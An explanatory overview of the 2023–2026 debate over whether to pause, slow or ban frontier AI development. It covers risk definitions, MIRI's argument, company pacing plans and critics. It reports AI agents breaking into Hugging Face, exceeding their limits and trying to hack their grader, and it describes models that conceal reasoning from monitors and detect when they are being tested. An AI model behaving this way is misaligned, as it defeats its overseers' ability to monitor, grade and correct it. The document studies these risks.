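# Whether Present-Day AI Systems Pose a Catastrophic Threat That Justifies Urgent Intervention, and Who Should Decide

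## What the dispute is about

Since 2023, and more intensely since September 2026, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous enough to justify drastic steps, such as withdrawing a model from use, halting the training of new ones or outlawing the most advanced kind. The argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that learn from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at any given time. The companies that build them include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Models increasingly work as AI agents, carrying out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human help.

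Many people on opposite sides agree that AI may one day be able to kill enormous numbers of people. They disagree about whether present-day systems pose such a threat and how soon more dangerous ones will replace them. "Present-day systems" means all existing models, including those a company uses only internally.

### Four questions that people run together

"Is AI a catastrophic threat that calls for action now?" sounds like one question, but it contains four.

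1. Could the models that exist now cause a catastrophe?
2. Will they soon lead to models that could?
3. Would a drastic step reduce the danger?
4. Who may order such a step?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims people intend for them. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. In the same post, Gaydio reported, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low". These views are consistent because he was worried about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which he thought could arise once AI builds smarter versions of itself. Someone with his views can still favor a halt today because the models he fears would come out of work already under way, but cannot justify it by the danger from current models such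 as Claude or ChatGPT.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took the danger seriously but doubted that a pause in AI training would address it. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Weeks earlier he had declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking for a halt to training, because he did not think that asking one group to stop would solve the problem.

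Who has the authority to intervene is a separate question. A person can think a halt wise and still deny that a company chief or a president has the standing to impose one. The signatories of the 2023 letter held that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Altman and the signatories could disagree about who should decide even if they agreed on every fact about the technology.

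### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm at least as severe as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, with human extinction as the extreme case. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports 272 experts' ratings of 24 kinds of AI risk, uses nearly the same threshold.

The two halves of the definition describe very different harms. A cyberattack on banks could cross the financial line without killing anyone, so a person who expects a catastrophe in this sense need not expect mass death, let alone human extinction. Looser terms cause more confusion. Researchers trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some researchers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people who give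 the same number may be forecasting different events.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an agreed body of evidence. Its second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and is responsible for its content. A team of more than 30 people writes it, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations comments on the drafts. The published list of nominators includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat.

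The International AI Safety Report summarizes research and recommends no policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave its people exposed. The report does not assess which mistake is worse, and much of the dispute over urgent action is about that question.

They judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, based on work published before December 2025. Axios repeated the finding in September 2026 as a verdict on "today's systems". By then the evidence was at least nine months old and included none of that summer's incidents.

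A second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a similar name and is also led by Bengio, as one of its co-chairs. The UN General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts in August 2025. The panel published its first brief in September 2026, and its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes that brief. Bengio also campaigns under his own name, and his speeches are not findings of either group.

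### Three routes to harm

Misuse is harm that results when a model does what its user wants, for example when it helps someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards such as filters, refusals, monitoring and rules about who gets access. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should block. Universal jailbreaks work broadly and narrow ones only in particular cases, so the significance of a reported jailbreak depends on which kind it is. The most important measure of misuse risk is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Researchers estimate it by giving one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then comparing how well they do. A model can hold a great deal of dangerous knowledge and still add little risk if the same knowledge is in a library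 or if an attacker's main obstacle is getting and handling materials. Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to prevent because users can more easily remove the safeguards.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The usual starting point is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding good behavior in training rather than writing the aims out, so the model may learn something close to what they wanted but not the same. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That error is harmless, but the worry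 is that a far more capable system with an equally wrong aim would pursue that aim more successfully by hiding what it was doing and resisting shutdown. Loss of control requires three conditions: the system is able to undermine control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it where it can do damage, for example with permission to move money or access to cloud computers.

Sources define this route differently, which affects the argument. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses it whenever humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An agent that escaped human control for a weekend before engineers shut it down might meet the panel's definition but not the stricter one.

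AI can also raise the danger by speeding up its own development. Programs that write code and run experiments already help to build their successors. If they come to do most of that work, each generation may be better at building the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The danger would be indirect, because testers, lawmakers and alignment researchers would have to keep up with systems that change faster than people can study them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement "the nightmare scenario" because it could end in systems too capable for their makers to control. It also makes present threats harder to separate from future ones, since a model that could not itself hurt anyone may help to build one that can, even if the company never releases it to the public.

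### What people propose to do

Proposals run from paperwork to prohibition. The table sets them out in rough order of severity for the companies that build AI.

| Step | What it requires | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer reports test results, incidents and safety plans | All development and use |
| Outside testing | Assessors from outside the company examine a model | Development, and release unless the results block it |
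| Restricted release | The developer limits who may use a model, or for what | Use by approved customers and by the company itself |
| Recall | The developer withdraws a model that people already use | Other models, and work on successors |
| Speed limit | Developers slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up | Development, at a lower rate |
| Pause | Developers stop training more capable models for a set time or until stated conditions hold | Use of existing models |
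| Ban | The law forbids a class of systems | Everything outside that class |

An urgent intervention is a burdensome restriction imposed before harm has occurred, such as a blocked release, a recall, a pause or a ban. Disclosure and testing are not urgent interventions, though they supply information that might justify a harsher step. Some testing is done by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. They see far more than assessors who have only a few days with a finished product. Company leaders usually use "pacing" to mean speed limits.

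Some stronger measures apply only when an AI system reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer or government has set in advance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety plans in 2025, and these plans typically take this if-then form. Most such commitments are voluntary.

The order in the table is not exact. A hospital that relies on a particular model would suffer more from the recall of that model than from a six-month halt in training new ones. The US government brought about such a recall in June 2026, when it ordered two Anthropic models offline. A pause and a ban can also be hard to tell apart. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a second statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support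 for doing so. That ban would end once its conditions were met, and a pause "until stated conditions hold" could last just as long.

A harsher measure does not always protect better, either. A pause on training does not stop people from misusing models already on sale. A recall takes a product away from its customers but does not necessarily stop the company from using the same model in its own research, where self-improvement would happen. No one can recall an open-weight model, because copies are on other people's machines.

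### From the 2023 letters to December 2026

In 1951, before there was an AI industry, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade. The policy dispute dates from March 22, 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, about a week earlier. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The letter also raised concerns other than catastrophe, including propaganda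 and the loss of jobs.

The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but critics attacked it from two directions. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI, was among those who thought it focused on science fiction and neglected those harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite stop. No pause followed, and companies trained much larger models.

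On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did academics such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They could all sign because the statement did not specify a measure, a deadline or who should take charge. It also did not mention the models of the day. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the signatories made, since they had compared how much priority the two risks should get and not how likely they were.

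The warnings of September 2026 came from people closer to the work and gave shorter timelines. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that those building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two colleagues still at the company, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of his account. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Amodei said that weekend that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time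 on safeguards, and asked the industry to slow down.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suggested that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to sell shares, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). A company that tells investors its product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling them that the product is powerful. This suspicion fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who had just given up his job, and it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true.

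By then people could also argue about what existing AI systems had done. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, though the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Two days later, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called the threat unprecedented.

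As of December 2026, people still disagree about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a US ban on superintelligence, which has not become law. Amodei and Altman have both asked for slower development, but Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping, only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". People who want a halt see this position as accepting the danger but rejecting the remedy, while those who think the danger is overstated believe it already concedes too much.

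## The case for halting or slowing AI development now

People who want to halt AI development and those who only want to slow it describe the danger in much the same way. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he wrote that the answer might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Five days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei had just published a plan to slow development without halting it. The blogger paddo (2026) compared the two texts in *I Agree With Jacob* and concluded that the men agreed only on the diagnosis.

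### The argument they share

Both camps accept something like this:

1. AI is improving at a quickening rate, partly because AI now does some of the work of building AI.
2. Methods for keeping AI safe are improving more slowly.
3. If a capable enough system fails, people may be unable to undo the damage.
4. Anyone who waits for proof of serious harm may therefore wait too long, so restrictions have to come first.

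Amodei dates the change in the first premise to about the summer of 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at the same pace into recursive self-improvement. Neither man claims that AI already builds its successors alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane stated OpenAI's position that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", although the company's agents could do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

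Pachocki also gave a detailed account of why safety methods lag. Developers have two main ways of teaching a model good conduct. They can reward it in training for following written principles, which works well in ordinary cases but may fail in situations the training never covered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, they refrained from tricking people into helping them but ignored other limits on what they were supposed to do. Developers can also train a model on material that brings out a well-behaved character, but if they then train it hard on difficult goals, it may learn to bend its well-behaved reasoning until it justifies whatever reaches the goal.

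Because neither method is reliable, developers also monitor what their models do. OpenAI relies mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The company tries not to reward or penalize this text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its reasoning. Pachocki reported that this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

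This is harder to dismiss as marketing than talk of extinction, because a company gains little by announcing that its main safety check is becoming less reliable. But it describes a trend, and Pachocki wrote in the same essay that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", conceded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The second premise can be true even if models get safer every year, as long as their abilities grow faster than their safety improves.

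The third premise covers very different failures. Amodei's example is a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet, and people might recover from that, though slowly and after great harm. Most advocates of a halt have extinction in mind, which allows no recovery, so they put much more weight on getting things right the first time.

The conclusion of the shared argument leaves open how large a restriction should be. A company that delayed a model by six weeks would be acting before proof of harm, and so would a government that banned such models for twenty years. The argument therefore needs further steps to justify a halt.

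### From present methods to "stop now"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, make the most uncompromising case. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the claim in its title. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers predicted "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade. They would not rule out such AI arriving within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

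Yudkowsky and Soares start from the risk that training gives a model aims its developers did not intend. They compare training with evolution, which favored ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. Similarly, a model that developers reward for being helpful might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training.

While a model is weak, its developers can notice such an error and retrain the model. A superintelligence would have a reason to hide the error, because people who noticed it would try to correct the system or switch it off. The system would also be able to resist them. On this account, it would kill people without needing to hate them, because they were in its way or because it had another use for the resources that keep them alive.

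Yudkowsky stresses that researchers would get no second try at making superintelligence safe. In other fields they can learn from failure and start again, but he expects the first failure with superintelligence to kill everyone. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and he guessed that year that solving safety could take at least half as long, or at least 30 years.

The argument for stopping can be broken into six steps, and only some of them depend on today's models.

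| Step | Does it depend on today's models? |
|---|---|
| 1. Present methods, with more computing power and more help from AI, can reach superintelligence, perhaps within years. | Yes. The evidence is how fast models have improved and how much research they can do. |
| 2. These methods do not let developers reliably choose a system's aims, or check them. | Partly. Failures in today's models support it, but the worry is about how aims carry over to situations unlike training. |
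| 3. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could overpower humanity and would have reason to. | No. It is an inference about systems that do not exist. |
| 4. Developers would get no second attempt. | No. It follows from step 3. |
| 5. Nobody can say in advance which round of training will cross the line. | Partly. It depends on how well researchers can predict and measure abilities. |
| 6. Developers should therefore stop now and stay stopped until they know how to proceed safely. | No. It is a judgment about which risks are worth taking. |

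None of the six steps requires an existing model to be able to cause a catastrophe, so a company does not rebut the argument by showing that its current model is safe to sell.

Pachocki does not advocate a halt, but his remarks give some support to the fifth step. He described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and added that it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a system is. If developers could forecast abilities well, they could keep working and stop just short of danger.

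The third and fourth steps have the least evidence, because nobody can test them without building the kind of AI they describe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which presents a method for writing down what a person must understand before deciding to deploy an AI system. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and then on the book's argument, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher, and found that they could apply it to both. When uncertainty is low, a decision-maker can rely on direct measurements of the system, but when it is very high, the support may have to come from structural and theoretical arguments. The trial was a test of the method and was not meant to show that Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

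However, they also noted that it may be useful to know that we are unable to understand highly advanced AI, which helps the case for a halt. If developers could not explain why Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, that might be enough reason not to build a superintelligence, even for someone who is not sure the two are right.

Evidence could still weaken the argument. If progress stalled well short of superintelligence, that would undercut the first step. Developers could undercut the second by learning to predict how a model's aims carry over to new situations, provided their predictions were repeatedly confirmed. Good behavior in ordinary use would be much weaker evidence, since a system with the wrong aims might behave just as well until it had the power to act on them openly.

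### Irving and Coxon

Geoffrey Irving also thinks the time to pause is now, though he is less certain that AI will lead to catastrophe. He is a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and said that human actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. He did not claim that the number was precise. It reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI remain open and that researchers will not settle them until it is too late to change course, so "we will have to act despite the uncertainty."

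Irving also tried to make the third step of the argument more concrete. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized his essay, a superintelligent system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone:

- hacking, so that it could take over computers and move between them;
- persuasion, so that people would act on its behalf;
- concealment of its thoughts from humans;
- planning and coordination among many agents.

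Irving argued that the skills on his list are close to what AI companies deliberately train for, and that concealment is already more common in the latest models. His list ties the argument more closely to present-day systems than the book's thesis does, because researchers can measure each skill as it develops. But it doesn't specify how much of each skill would be enough to pose a catastrophic threat, which anyone setting a limit would need to know.

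A 50 percent estimate that rests on unresolved disputes mostly reflects how divided the experts are. But Irving's case for a pause would hold even if the estimate were much lower. If the chance were 5 percent, waiting for experts to settle the disputes would be no more sensible if they still wouldn't settle them until it was too late.

Coxon's argument is about competition. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In his resignation posts, which Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *'Gambling with our lives'*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are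 gambling with our lives* (2026) stressed that Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such systems.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals, but he feared what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had spent only four months at Anthropic and gave up money by leaving two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. He also said that models can detect when people are testing them, which he called "a daily fact" of the work. If a model behaves better under observation, a good test result is weaker evidence that it is safe.

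The most damaging support for Coxon came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at the company. He replied that it was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger is better placed to judge this than Coxon because he works on alignment, which was never Coxon's job.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), which Eli Lifland wrote for the group, describes what would follow. American negotiators would try very hard to reach an international agreement to slow down. If that failed, and only if China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence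 whatever happened, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, while looking for ways to slow China.

Lifland wants the pause to cover research into better methods as well as the training of larger models. Otherwise, a company could keep developing those methods through smaller experiments and apply them once the pause ended.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the last stage of the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so it makes no difference whether Americans or Chinese build it, and resuming development to stay ahead makes no sense. The AI Futures Project cares who leads because a careful developer with a lead can use some of that lead to work on safety. Its stated aim is to prevent "existentially dangerous" AI until people know "with high confidence" how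 to build such systems safely, and it prefers to do this through a pause.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei did not want the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, and he still thinks it would have made little sense. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks, so studying the dangers of advanced AI in them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

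Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind about slowing AI development. The first was the acceleration described above, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but it alarmed him because the agents attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He wrote that a more capable swarm with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe. He also warned against treating the break-in as OpenAI's failure alone, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

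His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company admits a team of them, for example from the research nonprofit METR. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
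2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

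Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and in November Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators. The first step is meant to let outsiders confirm that a company that promises to slow down actually does, but it does not itself slow development.

Slowing down would give researchers more time to study the models that now exist. Amodei called these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of ability and used that time to advance alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants to use the technology.

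### OpenAI and the employees' letter

OpenAI gradually reached a position close to Amodei's. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Sam Altman and Pachocki asked for an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed". By September, Pachocki was writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Lehane added that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system whose risks it could not contain, and wanted standards for when everyone should do so.

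In November Pachocki made this more specific by proposing shared ceilings that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The ceilings would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). A model effectively choosing among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10. Better models score lower, so a ceiling on ability would be a minimum perplexity. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026) that Pachocki did not say where the first ceiling should be or when it might take effect.

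Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a joint essay on November 30. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as confidence in safety grew. They went further than Amodei in arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. That would be a reason for a limit even after researchers had solved alignment. But the same site's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report, noted that they had not explained how anyone would enforce the limit. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain by reasoning at length. A company could therefore stay under the ceiling and still build something much more capable.

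Both companies have held back some work while continuing the rest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that both were releasing some models first to selected partners and delaying others, and that OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". It also called "pacing", the word the leading companies had settled on, "more anodyne". The term's mildness is part of its appeal, since people who disagree about almost everything else can endorse it.

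*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, appeared in July. Nolan (2026) soon reported that more than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it. The signatories, who included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, warned that AI research done by AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that industry and government "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for doing so.

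The 1,200 employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary could sign it as a precaution, so the signatures are not evidence that all the signers support a halt, or even immediate pacing. Some do go that far. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a personal comment that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive.

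The letter is stronger evidence about why nobody stops alone. Its signatories work for competing companies, and they agreed that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. All the laboratories might be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slowed down alone would fall behind while the others kept advancing. Coxon makes the same observation, but he treats it as a reason to take the decision away from the companies.

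### Can slowing down buy enough time?

In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". He also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

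Lifland disputes that last claim. He reads Amodei as suggesting that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though he admits that Amodei never quite says so, and global coordination is one of Amodei's three steps. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and also an international deal, because the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them.

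Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different targets. Amodei claims that one or two extra years could "greatly reduce" the risk, but a greatly reduced risk can still be far from very small. If the extra time cut the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 5, Amodei's claim would be correct and Lifland would still be right to want more time. But Amodei has also promised that the risk would become very small, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

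Recent experience supports the longer estimate. OpenAI recognized the value of reading a model's chain of thought when it developed its first reasoning models, and the method became one of its most important safety tools. Within about two years of releasing the first of those models, the company reported that it could rely on the method less and less. There are now many more researchers, with far better tools, and they may find a more durable method. Still, it would be rash to plan on a lasting solution by 2028.

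It is also unclear whether the proposed measures would give researchers even one more year. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland likes the idea and modeled its effect, assuming it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small. The median delay was about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These estimates are very uncertain, and Amodei intends other limits as well, but they suggest the waiting period would provide only a fraction of the time he says researchers need. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

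In 2023, Amodei asked what people would do with the time a pause gave them. His opponents can now answer that, if today's models offer a wealth of material for safety research, researchers could use a full halt to study them without the distraction of new ones. Pachocki has a better reply to this than Amodei does. Safety advances in recent years have been closely tied to advances in ability. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, did not exist until models reasoned in writing. Researchers who stopped making more capable models might therefore run out of useful discoveries. Pachocki also thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI against other people's dangerous systems. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

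This reply has some force against a thirty-year halt, but much less against a halt of two or three years. Models that can deceive people and break into computers are new, and researchers probably haven't yet learned most of what they can from them. Pachocki himself says that greater ability has recently made models harder to monitor.

### Is a pause possible?

Amodei also objects that a halt is infeasible. In January 2026 he thought even a substantial slowdown was. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. By September he wanted democracies to slow down anyway. He can hold both views only if democracies can slow down without the US losing its lead, and he does say that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice that lead.

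Amodei's best answer to the AI Futures Project is that the United States can begin a slowdown on its own, immediately, and end it before China catches up. A long pause needs China's agreement, and starting one without it would use up the lead that gives American developers room to be careful. The drawback of Amodei's position is that the length of the lead limits how much safety work gets done, whether or not the work is finished by then. He also wants a deal with China, but his plan depends on one less than a plan that requires many years does.

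Lifland answers that the pause would start the negotiations. A country has little credibility when it asks a rival to stop while its own companies press ahead, and it gains credibility by stopping first. His group's proposal does not assume that China will agree. If the talks collapsed, American companies would resume development, and the United States would have lost some time but learned whether a deal was possible.

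The plan's weak point is how much time it would lose. The group thinks the safety work needs years, so by its own standards a pause of a few months would do little for safety, and nearly all of the pause's value would lie in the deal it might produce. If the talks dragged on, American negotiators would have to decide whether China was bargaining in good faith or using the pause to catch up, and each month they took to decide would shorten the lead that the fallback depends on.

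## The case against emergency measures

Advocates of a halt and advocates of a slowdown disagree about how long to delay AI development. Many critics think the downsides of a delay would be too great, or that no delay is needed. These critics also disagree with one another. Some expect no superintelligence at all, some want the United States to build it first, and at least one wants the government to intervene anyway.

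### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The essay presents AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge of them, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but they think these will take decades and that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

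Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, such as writing a program or designing an experiment. Power is the ability to change the world to suit one's aims, and it also takes money, equipment, legal permission and other people's cooperation. A model might be capable of running a bank without having control of one. The title of an October interview with Narayanan, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), summarizes the distinction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

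The second part of the argument is that adoption is slow. Before a new ability affects many people, companies have to build products around it, organizations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve it. In 2025, the technology publisher O'Reilly relayed an example from Sam Altman. Reasoning models had been available for about a year, but fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users chose them on a given day. Such delays give institutions many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worried less about how fast laboratories improve their models than about how people use them.

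Criminals, however, can use AI without waiting for a company to reorganize. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the economic half of the thesis but not its optimism about safety. He concluded that AI is not normal, because it can develop dangerous new abilities that even its developers did not foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

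Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They agreed that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers. But they asked for a higher standard of justification the more an intervention has of three features:

- it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it;
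- it burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, such as a company whose customers might misuse its product;
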